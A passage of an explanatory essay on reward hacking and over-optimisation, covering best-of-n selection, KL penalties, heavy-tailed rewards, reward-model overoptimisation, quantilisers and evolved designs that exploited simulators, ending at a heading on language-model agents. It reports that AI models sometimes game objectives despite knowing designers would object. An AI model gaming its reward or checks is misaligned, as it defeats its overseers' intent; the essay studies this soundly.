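This result depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that the exploit outscores everything else. If 1 honest proposal in 10 also gets full marks and the optimiser breaks ties at random, the chance of returning an exploit never rises above 1 percent, however large n is. Program repair is closer to this case, because a correct patch also passes all the tests. The second is that every task has the same exploit rate. If 1 task in 100 has an exploit rate of 10 percent and the others have no exploits, the average is still 1 in 1,000, but even unlimited search returns exploits on only 1 percent of tasks.

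### Measuring selection pressure

Researchers often measure selection pressure by how far the results have moved from the base distribution. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a new distribution P and a base distribution Q, it is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x) / Q(x)),

where the sum covers every candidate x and the logarithm is natural. P(x)/Q(x) is how many times more likely the candidate has become, and the formula averages the logarithm of this ratio over the candidates that P produces. If P and Q are the same, the divergence is 0. If P keeps only the top tenth of Q, each remaining candidate is ten times as likely as before, so the divergence is log 10, or about 2.3.

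For best-of-n sampling, a candidate that outscores a fraction F of the base distribution is nFⁿ⁻¹ times as likely to be returned as it is to come up in a single draw. Averaging the logarithm of this ratio gives

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

This is 3.6 for n = 100, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 8.2 for n = 10,000. Each tenfold increase in n adds only about 2.3, but in the example, raising n from 100 to 1,000 changes exploits from a small minority of the results to a majority.

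The formula assumes that no single candidate makes up a noticeable share of the base distribution. If the exploit in the example is a single solution, a search that always returns it has a KL divergence of log 1,000, or 6.9, and further sampling can't raise the divergence. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) compares the formula with exact values and shows that the true divergence levels off in this way.

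### When more selection still helps

Selection goes wrong in the example because the largest errors in the score belong to solutions of little value. Independent noise, the cause of regressional failure, is much less harmful. Suppose the score is V + X, where V is the true value and X is the noise, and both are normally distributed around zero. As Gao, Schulman and Hilton prove in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, the average true value of solutions that score u is then

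u × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)).

If the true value and the error have the same variance, a score of 4 predicts a true value of 2. If the error has three times the variance of the true value, the same score predicts a true value of 1, but selecting for higher scores still raises the expected true value.

The user will still be disappointed, because the chosen solution is usually worth less than its score. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its name. In its example, quoted in the online entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options are each worth exactly zero, and their estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the option chosen is worth 0.85 less than its estimate on average. With 30 options, the expected disappointment is about two standard deviations, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat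 It*.

The disappointment shrinks when the options' true values differ. Smith and Winkler (2007) later corrected an error in their simulation and found that the disappointment shrinks more slowly than they had first reported. When the true values are 1 apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not the 0.22 in the original paper, though the person picks the best option 73 percent of the time. When they are 3 apart, the expected disappointment is 0.07 and the person picks the best option 98 percent of the time.

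Smith and Winkler recommend starting with a prior belief about the true values and using each estimate to update it, which pulls high estimates down. This corrects the user's expectation but often doesn't change which option they choose. If all the options have the same prior and equally noisy estimates, the option with the highest estimate still ranks first. The optimiser's curse is therefore a milder problem than an exploit, because the disappointed user may still have the best option available.

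### Light and heavy tails

More selection can stop helping if very large errors are common enough. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of a value above x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, examine what happens when someone accepts only solutions for which V + X is at least t, and then raises t without limit. They prove that the average true value of the accepted solutions falls back to that of the base distribution if:

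- V and X are independent, and V has a finite mean.
- X is subexponential, a slightly stronger condition than being heavy-tailed. It means roughly that when the sum of two such errors is huge, one of them is responsible for nearly all of it.
- The tail of V is sufficiently lighter than the tail of X. The chance of a value above t must shrink relative to the chance of an error above t, by more than a factor of t.

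Under these conditions, a solution with a score of 1,000 almost certainly has an ordinary value and an enormous error, so it was selected for its error alone. By contrast, the average true value grows without limit as t rises if V and X are independent, V has no upper limit, and X has a light tail that falls faster than any exponential.

Heavy tails also weaken a common safeguard. Developers who train a language model on people's ratings usually keep it close to the original model by subtracting from its reward a penalty proportional to its KL divergence from the original. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the original model's rewards are heavy-tailed, some policy has an arbitrarily high average reward and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

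For example, suppose the chance of a reward above t is 1/t³. A reward above 1,000 comes up once in a billion tries. A policy that raises this to once in 1,000 tries increases the average reward by at least about 1, at a KL divergence of only 0.013. If the policy instead produces rewards above a million once in a million tries, the average rises by at least as much, at a divergence below 0.00003. With normally distributed rewards, a divergence of 0.013 can't raise the average by more than 0.16 standard deviations.

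The theorem shows that such policies exist, not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two openly available reward models. They used both models to score 30,000 strings of random text, and the larger one to score 16,000 texts written by a language model. The rewards mostly looked normally distributed, although the larger model's results on random text were ambiguous. A search for texts with extreme rewards found none high enough for a policy to exploit while staying close to the original model. They couldn't search every possible text, so this doesn't rule out heavy tails.

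Light tails aren't enough if the errors depend on value. Suppose that V is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and that solutions with V between −1 and 1 get large, normally distributed errors while all others get none. The errors average zero at every value and have light tails. But nearly all of the very highest scores belong to solutions with V between −1 and 1, so the user gets something worth at most about 1 however hard she selects. Kwa and colleagues suspect that some kind of dependence between error and value explains why real reward models fail under heavy optimisation even though their rewards look light-tailed.

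Capping the reward removes the heavy tail, but this can cause a problem when the real outcomes are heavy-tailed, as profits from trading shares are. A trading agent with a capped reward would have no incentive to distinguish very large gains or losses from even larger ones.

### Over-optimising a reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this failure in 2022 with language models from the GPT-3 family. Asking people to judge the results at every level of optimisation would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This "gold" model labelled the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised a language model's answers against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with both the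 proxy and the gold model.

The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gold score:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in quality over the original model. The coefficient α describes how much each unit of distance adds to quality, and β describes how quickly that benefit wears off. For best-of-n, quality peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its original level at d = α/β. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak comes at d = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 samples per answer. Losing the whole gain would take about 200 billion samples, so best-of-n would hardly ever get that far in practice.

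Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so quality declined less under optimisation. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Making the language model itself larger didn't make quality peak earlier, but the researchers tested only two sizes.

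In the reinforcement-learning runs, a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping the training earlier. Reinforcement learning also used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar effect, so the same divergence can correspond to different amounts of optimisation in different methods. Unlike best-of-n, which doesn't change what the model is likely to propose, reinforcement learning makes a rewarded exploit more likely to come up again.

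The researchers attribute most of the fall in quality to extremal failure, in which answers move outside the range the proxy was trained on. Because the gold model imperfectly copied people's judgements, the curves don't show any exploit that fooled both models.

Training without a separate reward model doesn't remove the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, and used GPT-4 to judge quality. The 2022 curve for reinforcement learning also fitted these results.

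### When to stop

If quality rises before it falls, a designer could stop the search at the peak. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) tested how often such a peak occurs. The researchers generated small artificial environments, such as grids and branching trees, and paired a randomly chosen true reward with proxies that resembled it to varying degrees. In 19.3 percent of the experiments, the true reward was lower at full optimisation of the proxy than at some weaker level.

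Skalse and colleagues' theorem implies that nearly every imperfect proxy is hackable when policies may act at random, yet about four in five experiments showed no such fall. The experiments used random rewards, which may behave quite differently from the ones people write, so the 19.3 percent that did show a fall isn't an estimate for real tasks.

Karwowski and colleagues explain the fall geometrically. A policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each state. The possible combinations of these frequencies form a solid with flat faces, and each reward rises steadily in one direction through it. Optimisation moves in the proxy's direction until it hits a face, then slides along the face, which may lower the true reward.

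For example, suppose the packing robot starts idle and can spend at most 10 units of effort on speed s and care c combined. Its work is worth s + 2c, but the proxy is 2s + c. The steepest way to raise the proxy adds two units of speed for each unit of care. The robot runs out of spare effort at about s = 6.7 and c = 3.3, where its work is worth 13.3. From there it can raise the proxy only by giving up care for speed, and it ends at s = 10 and c = 0, where its work is worth 10.

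The stopping rule needs an upper limit, θ, on the angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's direction. The search stops when the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times the gain from moving in the proxy's direction. In the robot's case, the angle is about 37 degrees and its sine is 0.6. The proxy rises by 2.24 per unit at first, so the threshold is 1.34. Once the robot runs out of spare effort, the gain drops to 0.71 per unit, and the rule stops the search at the true reward's peak.

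The rule prevented a fall in every experiment, but it sacrificed between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It stops when any true reward within the angle θ could start to fall, even though most of them would have kept rising. If the robot's work had been worth 3s + 2c, stopping at the same point would have given 26.7 instead of 30. The rule is also no longer guaranteed to prevent a fall if the designer underestimates θ. Karwowski and colleagues therefore recommend it mainly where avoiding a fall is essential.

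### Newer work on reward models

Recent studies still find that quality rises and then falls, but they say more about how far one can safely optimise. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, relate the limit to the amount of data behind the proxy. In their model, the true values of possible answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. If the proxy comes from M comparisons and the optimiser may use a KL divergence of up to K, the average gain can't exceed

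σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. Once K exceeds the logarithm of the data, more optimisation can't raise the limit any further and risks over-optimising. For best-of-n sampling, this means that the useful number of samples grows at most roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons.

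More data helps slowly. If every answer is relevant, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the limit by only about 40 percent.

Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy they found the number of samples, up to 8,192, that gave the highest gold score. The gain at this peak grew with the square root of log M, as the theory predicts. This fitted the results far better than growth in proportion to M or √M, though for the smallest proxy, growth in proportion to log M fitted almost equally well. The pattern persisted when random noise reversed about a third of the labels. These experiments also used a model in place of people, and the researchers list tests with human preferences as future work.

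Other studies change how the optimiser uses the score. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a proof that best-of-n sampling leads to reward hacking when n is large. It studies a softer version that can be set anywhere between picking an answer at random and picking the top-scoring one. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) starts from the idea that reward models fail on unfamiliar answers and adds a pessimistic penalty to the selection. In its experiments, ordinary best-of-n sampling got better and then worse as n grew, while the version with the penalty kept improving.

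### Quantilisers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed limiting selection pressure without trying to repair the score. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises her design, called a quantiliser. It works in five steps:

1. Choose a base distribution, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely a person is to take them.
2. Choose a fraction q, such as a tenth.
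3. Rank the actions by their expected score.
4. Keep the highest-ranked actions that together make up a fraction q of the base distribution.
5. Pick one of these at random, in proportion to its probability in the base distribution.

With q = 1 this simply imitates the base distribution, and as q approaches zero it approaches ordinary maximisation.

A quantiliser can't make any action more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. With q set to a tenth, an exploit that makes up 1 in 1,000 proposals comes up at most 1 percent of the time, however high it scores. The expected harm from anything the designer failed to foresee is likewise at most ten times what it would be under the base distribution. A limit on KL divergence doesn't guarantee this, because it restricts only an average. In the heavy-tailed example, a divergence of 0.013 made a one-in-a-billion event a million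 times as likely, whereas a quantiliser with q set to a tenth could make it at most ten times as likely.

Best-of-10 sampling also makes each candidate at most ten times as likely, and gives an exploit rate of just under 1 percent. But its honest solutions average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, compared with about 1.75 for the quantiliser. A commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* calls best-of-n almost as good and easier to implement, and thinks Taylor's important result was the optimality theorem, by which no method does better than quantilising if all we know about the true cost is that its expected value under the base distribution is within some limit.

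However, the quantiliser also rarely finds the best honest solutions. The best honest solution among 100 proposals averages 2.51, and an honest solution in the top ten-thousandth of the base distribution comes up only once in 1,000 tries. The cap applies to unexpected improvements as well as exploits, because both are rare in the base distribution and the quantiliser cannot distinguish them.

The guarantee is also weaker when exploits are more common in the base distribution. If people would propose an exploit 5 percent of the time, the cap is 50 percent. MIRI adds that ordinary quantilisers do badly in repeated games, and when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected scores. The risk adds up over repeated choices. Someone who uses the quantiliser in the example for 100 decisions has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one exploit, compared with 9.5 percent for the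 base distribution.

Another objection to any agent that settles for a good enough result is that it might achieve that result by building a second agent that maximises. Taylor's design avoids this if people would very rarely delegate a task that way, because the base distribution then gives such plans very little probability.

It's also unclear how to build a quantiliser. The online entry *Quantilization* calls it more of a theoretical tool than a practical design, and a comment in Forethought's newsletter describes training one as an open problem. When the generator is fixed, a quantiliser is easy to approximate, for example by drawing 1,000 proposals and picking one at random from the 100 that score highest. It's harder for an agent that acts over many steps, because the designer needs a base distribution over whole plans, and sampling from it may take a lot of compute.

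## Machine-made designs in hardware, structures and simulated physics

Quantilisers limit how far an optimiser can pursue a score that nobody fully trusts. An engineer can often make the score more reliable instead, by simulating a wing or circuit more accurately, or by building it and measuring how it performs. She may also have a human design for the same job to compare it with.

Some machine-made designs have scored well because of errors in a simulation, requirements missing from the specification, or physical effects nobody planned to use. Others have scored well because they were better designs.

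### Errors in a simulation

Lehman and colleagues describe how Robert Feldt used evolutionary search in 1997 to write control software for the brakes that slow aircraft as they land on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the software varies the pressure on the drums. A good controller stops the aircraft quickly, with little stress on the aircraft, hook, cable or pilot. Feldt expected the search to take many generations, but it found nearly perfect controllers almost immediately, even for heavy bombers.

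He couldn't find a bug in the search, so he suspected the simulator. It stored each force as a number with a maximum size, and any larger force rolled over to zero, like an old car's mileage counter. The evolved controllers, which would presumably have wrecked the aircraft on a real carrier, created forces so large that the simulator sometimes recorded them as zero. They got a perfect score because zero force meant no stress.

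When Karl Sims bred simulated creatures to swim and jump, some of them benefited from errors in his simulator. The simulator advanced time in small steps, which worked well for ordinary movements but accumulated errors during fast ones. Some swimmers twitched small body parts very quickly, and the errors drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds. Some jumpers knocked the corners of two body parts together in a way that made the collision code throw them into the air. After Sims fixed these bugs, the search produced many other ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics.

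Nick Cheney and colleagues later bred soft robots made of small cells. To save computing time, their simulator took longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells, which it treated as more stable. The search produced robots with only a few cells. Their time steps were so long that the lowest cells could sink into the ground before the simulator detected a collision and pushed them back up. These pushes gave the robots free energy, which made them vibrate and drift swiftly across the ground. To prevent this, the researchers set a larger minimum body size, increased the damping on contact with the ground and changed how the simulator chose its time steps.

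Errors of this kind also affect ordinary engineering software. Structural optimisation programs divide the available space into small elements and select which to fill with material, usually to get the stiffest structure from a given amount. The results can contain areas where filled and empty elements alternate like a chessboard. SIMULIA's *Settings of the Mesh Filter*, a documentation page for one such program, shows a bending beam with this pattern. The beam isn't a valid design because many of its filled elements touch other filled elements only at a point.

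The pattern scores well because the calculation overstates its stiffness. In the simplest kind of square element, the movements of the four corners determine how the whole square deforms. A real chessboard structure would give way where the corners of the squares meet, because there is almost no material there. The simple elements can't represent this local bending, so the calculated joints are much stiffer than real ones would be. To remove this false advantage, engineers can use more detailed elements or apply a filter that averages over neighbouring elements.

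All these simulators were probably accurate enough for the designs their authors expected. But a search favours designs that the simulator overrates, so a simulator that is accurate for nearly every design can still be wrong about the one the search returns. Fixing one error may also just expose another, as happened with the carbon model.

### Requirements missing from the specification

A search can also return a useless design when the calculation is right. In 1990 the International Lens Design Conference asked its members to design the best possible lens system with a focal length of 100 mm from four pieces of the same glass, a problem known as the monochromatic quartet. According to *MQUARTET.LEN*, a support page from the optical software maker Lambda Research, people submitted 44 designs. The top five were essentially the same, which led to speculation that nobody could do better.

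Gagné, Beaulieu and colleagues (2007), in *Human-Competitive Lens System Design with Evolution Strategies*, combined evolutionary search with the local optimisation that lens designers already use. They scored each design by the size of the blurred spot it makes from a point of light. The best evolved design had a spot of 0.00167 mm, 23 percent smaller than the 0.00218 mm of the best human design, but its lens system was 23 metres long.

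Lehman and colleagues give a larger gain, saying that the evolved system outperformed the published designs "by a factor of two" and included a lens over 20 metres thick. The designers' own figures don't support a factor of two for this problem. They report a gain of nearly that size for a different lens, so Lehman and colleagues may have confused the two results.

The contest rules did not limit the length of the system. The design was a real advance on the puzzle of finding the smallest possible blur, and Gagné and colleagues point out that it refuted the belief that the 1990 entrants had found the best solution. But it was useless for a camera. Whether it counts as an exploit depends on whether the designer wanted to solve the puzzle or make something to put in a camera.

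The same group also evolved an imaging lens for a client's specification that experts at Canada's National Optics Institute had already spent about 40 hours designing a lens to meet. This specification did limit the size, to 44 mm from the front of the lens to the detector. *Evolutionary Algorithms Applied to Lens Design* (Thibault, Gagné and colleagues, 2005) reports that the evolved lens met the whole specification and was nominally almost twice as good as the experts' lens.

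No factory makes lenses exactly to the drawing, so the researchers simulated 20 copies of each design with ordinary errors in the glass and in the thickness, shape and position of the lenses. These errors increased the size of the blur by an average of 300 percent for the experts' design and 850 percent for the evolved one. The researchers estimated that 90 percent of lenses made to the experts' design would have a blur below 32 micrometres, compared with 63 micrometres for the evolved design. By this measure, the evolved design would have had about twice as much blur as the experts' design in production, even though it had half as much on paper.

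The score did not account for manufacturing errors. Thibault and colleagues say that an experienced designer discards lenses with awkward shapes, and that this judgement is hard to put into numbers. The expert who rejected the piles of underground rubble relied on the same kind of judgement.

### Wings tuned to a single flight condition

Wing design shows how a search can exploit the particular conditions in which the designer tests the wing. In 1987 Mark Drela, an aerodynamicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used traditional methods to design a wing section for Daedalus, a human-powered aircraft. About ten years later, he used an optimiser to look for a section with less drag (Drela, 1998, *Pros and Cons of Airfoil Optimization*).

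With no limits on its shape, the wing section became too thin to build. Drela then fixed its thickness at two points and the angles at both edges. He also had to fix the force that twists the wing, because the optimiser kept increasing it and the wing would have needed a heavier structure. He arrived at these constraints only after several attempts.

The score was the drag at a single lift coefficient, which describes how much lift a wing produces for its size and speed. Drela reports a 13 percent reduction in drag, although his two drag values imply about 16 percent. The new section had less drag than the old one only in a very narrow range around the lift coefficient he had chosen, and had more drag outside that range.

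The gain came from a small bump on the surface. On a wing like this, the smooth airflow separates from the surface, leaving a pocket of nearly still air between them. Further back, the flow becomes turbulent and reattaches, and the mixing there causes drag. The bump reduced this mixing by filling the pocket. But the pocket moves along the wing as the lift changes. At lower lift, the air separated from the bump itself and formed an even larger pocket. At higher lift, the flow became turbulent much earlier, so friction rose quickly and the wing soon stalled.

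Drela repeated the search with 5 to 40 adjustable parameters. Adding parameters reduced drag at the chosen condition, but over an ever narrower range, so he judged that the sections became considerably worse in practice. Prophet's larger search spaces had a similar drawback in program repair.

Drela tried to fix this by scoring the wing under more conditions. With two lift coefficients, the optimiser put two bumps on the wing. With six, it put on six, each where the pocket would be at one of the scored conditions. Drela calls this result "rather silly" and says that not even the most experienced aerodynamicist could have foreseen it. The six-bump section did perform slightly better than the original over the lower part of the lift range, but its shape would have been hard to build with the methods used for human-powered aircraft.

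Drela blames the way the problem was stated. He doesn't fault the calculation of drag or the optimiser, which he says gave "the demonstrably correct answer". He suggests that the number of scored conditions has to grow in proportion to the number of adjustable parameters, because each added parameter lets the optimiser shape the wing on a finer scale. Large searches therefore take a lot of computation. The designer can use fewer parameters, but may then exclude a much better wing.

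His second example turned out better. He started from a well-known section for aircraft that fly close to the speed of sound and scored it at 0.74 times the speed of sound. The optimiser cut the drag by 37 percent at that speed but increased it considerably at lower speeds. When he scored the section at four speeds between 0.68 and 0.76 times the speed of sound, the result looked like "an attractive improvement" on the original, despite a hollow on the underside and a rather thin trailing edge. Drela calculated both sets of improvements and reports no wind-tunnel tests of the new shapes.

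### Physical effects that nobody had planned to use

A search can avoid a simulator's errors by testing every candidate on real hardware. Adrian Thompson did this with a reprogrammable chip, a grid of small cells that each perform a simple logical operation and pass signals to their neighbours. In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1997), he describes how he bred a circuit to distinguish a 1 kilohertz tone from a 10 kilohertz tone. Ideally, it would output a steady 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other.

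Distinguishing the tones is easy for a circuit with a clock or a timing component, but Thompson allowed neither. The circuit had only 100 cells, each of which passes on a signal in a few billionths of a second. A cycle of the tones lasts about a hundred thousand times longer, and many people thought the cells couldn't tell the tones apart.

For each candidate, Thompson's equipment played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order and added up the output voltage during each burst. The score was

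|k₁ × (total for the 1 kHz bursts) − k₂ × (total for the 10 kHz bursts)| / 10,

where k₁ and k₂ are constants. When the two constants were equal, the search got stuck on circuits that just copied the input to the output. The measuring equipment responded slightly differently to the two frequencies, and this gave the useless circuits a small score. Thompson adjusted the constants until such circuits scored zero.

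The search then bred 50 circuits at a time for 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks. The final circuit's output switched cleanly between 0 and 5 volts and looked perfect on an oscilloscope. The circuit also sorted tones that the search had not used, giving one steady output for tones above about 4.5 kilohertz and the other for tones below about 1.6 kilohertz.

Only 32 of the 100 cells affected the circuit's behaviour, and some of these had no connection through which they could influence the output. Yet when Thompson held these last cells at a constant value, the circuit did worse, and much worse with one of them. He suggests that they affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

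Human designers deliberately exclude such effects. To keep a circuit simple enough to understand, they treat each cell as either on or off and assume that cells influence one another only through wires. Thompson scored each circuit only on its output, so the search could use any property of the silicon that helped. He thinks it reasonable to claim that the final circuit took up much less silicon than a human design would need, but he didn't compare it with one and concedes that a brilliant designer might prove him wrong.

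The circuit could keep time only by the physical properties of its cells, which vary with location and temperature. When Thompson moved it to another region of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 percent. Another circuit from the final population came within 0.1 percent of a perfect score in the new region, and 100 more generations restored full performance. The original circuit worked perfectly over the 10-degree temperature range that occurred during the search, but its output flickered at 23.5°C and 43°C, both outside that range.

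These results are milder than the usual account. Lehman and colleagues say that the circuit worked only at the laboratory's temperature and exploited manufacturing peculiarities of one particular chip. Thompson suggested that it might fail on a supposedly identical chip, but his paper reports a test only on a different part of the same chip.

Paul Layzell found stranger effects with a board of electronic switches that could connect ten transistors in almost any way. He wanted an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal, with a frequency of 25 kilohertz. Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, give the score as

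a + k (f_min / f_max) (f_target − |f_target − f|),

where a is the strength of the output, f is its average frequency and k is a constant. The ratio of the lowest to the highest measured frequency rewards a steady signal. The second term applied only above 60 hertz, so that a circuit couldn't score by picking up the 50-hertz hum of the British mains.

In early trials, Layzell rewarded only oscillation, but a random arrangement of transistors almost never oscillates. The search had nothing to build on, so he began rewarding strong output, even if it was only noise. Ten of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1 percent of the target frequency. Bird and Layzell describe these as the first oscillators evolved on real hardware to reach their target.

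Some of the other circuits scored highly without oscillating properly. They were amplifying radio signals from computers in the laboratory, and those signals stayed steady for the two thousandths of a second that each measurement lasted. The metal tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial, and an open switch gave the circuit the very high resistance it needed to detect such weak signals. Layzell had considered interference from the mains and ruled it out, but apparently he had not considered interference from computers.

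The successful oscillators were fragile too. Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30 percent. Some oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. In an earlier experiment, circuits had come to depend on the oscilloscope that Layzell used to measure them, because current flowed through it to earth. One of the oscillators didn't oscillate in simulation, even when the researchers included the stray electrical effects they expected.

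### Exploiting a model and exploiting the world

Feldt's brake controllers would have failed on every aircraft carrier because, like any design that exploits a simulator, they relied on something that existed only in software. Thompson's circuit relied on real physical effects, and it did tell the tones apart. A design that uses unplanned physics in this way may keep working until someone moves it, warms it up or replaces a part.

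That makes the second kind of failure harder to catch, because the usual check is to build the design and see whether it works. The oscillators that depended on the soldering iron would have passed a test in the same laboratory. It is better to test a design on a different bench, with other components or at a lower temperature, because this changes conditions that the design may depend on without anybody knowing.

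Whether a design is an exploit depends on what its designer wanted, not on whether it uses unplanned physics. The radio circuits were exploits because Layzell wanted an oscillator and they didn't oscillate. Thompson's circuit served his goal if he wanted to know what the chip could do. It would have been an exploit if he had wanted a design for mass production and the circuit had failed on other chips.

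### Designs that worked in practice

The best-known success is an antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 mission, which launched three small satellites in 2006. A contractor had designed a conventional antenna from four wires wound into a helix. Gregory Hornby and colleagues at NASA's Ames Research Center evolved an alternative in simulation, scoring each candidate by how well it would send and receive over the required range of directions and frequencies. The result looked like a bent paperclip. In tests on a mock-up of the spacecraft, two of the evolved antennas were 93 percent efficient, compared with 38 percent for two of the conventional ones.

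When NASA changed the planned orbit, the team changed how it scored designs to match and evolved a new antenna, which flew on the satellites. The search relied on a simulator, as Feldt's did, but the engineers built and measured the antennas before launch, so they would have noticed if the simulator had been badly wrong.

Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici used evolutionary search to set the strengths of the connections between a robot's light sensors and its wheels, and tested the candidates on physical robots from the start. Lehman and colleagues describe the robots as having two wheels, two motors and two light sensors. A well-known human design steers such a robot towards a light by connecting each sensor to the wheel on the opposite side. Some of the evolved robots reached the light by driving backwards, and others by spinning in loops that drifted towards it.

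Spinning kept working at high speeds despite looking inefficient, whereas the human design couldn't correct its course quickly enough. Spinning also coped better with differences between individual robots and was less likely to leave them stuck in corners. The search could find it more easily because a very large part of the search space produces spinning, while the human design needs a delicate balance between the connections.

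Professional designers told Peter Bentley that a computer couldn't invent even a table, so he tried it. His program searched for designs and scored them on requirements such as having a flat top, being light enough to carry, and staying upright under a load. It found several working tables, including the familiar four-legged kind and one with a small, heavy base. One of the designs was built, and the table was still in use nearly two decades later. The design worked, but nobody seems to have compared it with a human-designed table to see whether it was better.

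Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton University designs chips for high-frequency wireless signals. Conventional designers start from regular metal shapes whose behaviour they understand. The group trained a neural network to predict how any pattern of metal would behave, so a search could test irregular patterns far faster than with full simulations. The patterns look random, and people can't easily explain why they work. The group has built and measured chips using some of these designs.

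The clearest gain is in design time, since the method can produce in minutes a layout that might take specialists weeks. Performance is harder to compare fairly, because people would have to work on the same specification with similar effort. Researchers still argue about this comparison for chip floorplanning, the arrangement of a chip's main blocks. Sengupta has also warned that the method produces some faulty designs, which people have to catch.

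The search for better gravitational-wave detectors has gone furthest beyond what anyone can easily build. These instruments split a laser beam, send the parts down arms several kilometres long, and detect passing waves from tiny changes in the arms' length. Mario Krenn, Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari searched for new layouts of lasers, mirrors and beam splitters in *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2023), which appeared in a physics journal in 2025. They scored each layout by its simulated sensitivity to waves from particular sources, such as merging neutron stars or exploding stars.

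They report more than 50 layouts that outperform a planned next-generation detector in simulation, under constraints meant to reflect what engineers can build. Nobody has built one of these detectors at full scale, so the gains are still predictions. The physics of light in such instruments is well understood, which is a reason to trust this simulator more than one that models soft robots hitting the ground. But imperfect mirrors, stray light and vibration also affect a real detector, and a layout that depends on very precise settings could lose its advantage, as the evolved imaging lens did.

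### Why some designs survived

Using a simulator doesn't explain the difference, since Hornby's antenna came from a simulator and Layzell's radio came from real hardware. A simulator has to be accurate for the designs the search ends up with, and nobody knows in advance which those will be. The practical answer is to build or re-simulate the best few designs and check whether the gain is still there.

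Testing every candidate on hardware shows how each one actually performs under the test conditions, but it's slow. Thompson needed about five seconds per circuit, and roughly 250,000 tests took up most of his two to three weeks. Searching in simulation and testing only the winner on hardware needs far fewer measurements, but the search may spend all its time exploiting one error in the simulator and return nothing worth building.

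A designer can also test each candidate under varied conditions during the search. Thompson planned to test each circuit on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and voltages, so that a circuit that depended on one chip's peculiarities would score badly. Thibault and colleagues proposed accounting for manufacturing errors when scoring lenses. Their group had already included cost in the score, and Gagné and colleagues report that the search then found lenses of a given quality at a much lower estimated cost than the experts' design.

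Testing under varied conditions protects only against the changes that somebody thinks to include. Thompson's plan covered chips, temperature and voltage, but a circuit could still have come to depend on something like Layzell's soldering iron. A search can also fit a short list of conditions one by one, as Drela's six bumps show. Drawing new conditions at random for each test would make such fitting harder, but would also make the score noisier.

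Another approach leaves more of the choice to a person. A recent evolutionary method for six-element camera lenses returns thousands of candidates of several hundred kinds. Its best lens is slightly worse than a carefully tuned human design, but a lens designer can reject candidates that would be hard to make. The designer can thus use knowledge that the score leaves out, without having to specify it all before the search.

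A machine-made design is easier to judge when engineers can tell why it scores well. Drela could dismiss the bumps on his optimised aerofoil as soon as he saw how they changed the airflow. Krenn and colleagues worked out the principles behind some of their gravitational-wave detector layouts, which is useful evidence that those layouts would work while nobody can afford to build them. Bird and Layzell never fully explained how their evolved oscillators worked, so they could learn what a circuit depended on only by changing its surroundings and seeing whether it stopped.

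## Language-model agents, which know what people mean

The searches that produced Thompson's circuit and Drela's bumps had no information about the designer's goal beyond the score and the constraints. A language model starts with far more information, because it first learns to predict text that people wrote. Its proposals therefore tend to resemble human ones, and it can often state what a task is for.

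METR, an organisation that tests AI models, contrasts this with the boat in CoastRunners. The boat's agent didn't know what the objects in the game represented or how people meant to play it, so it couldn't have known that its designers didn't want it to circle in the lagoon. Recent language models can say which behaviour their designers would object to and why, but METR found that they sometimes behave that way anyway.

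The score still influences a language model during training, and can do so again while the model works. After learning from text, a model usually goes through reinforcement learning. For reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, this includes many maths and coding problems that a program can mark. A model working as an agent can also search for a solution by running commands, editing files, and testing and revising its attempts, sometimes while able to see the scoring program.

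### Exploits that programmers would recognise

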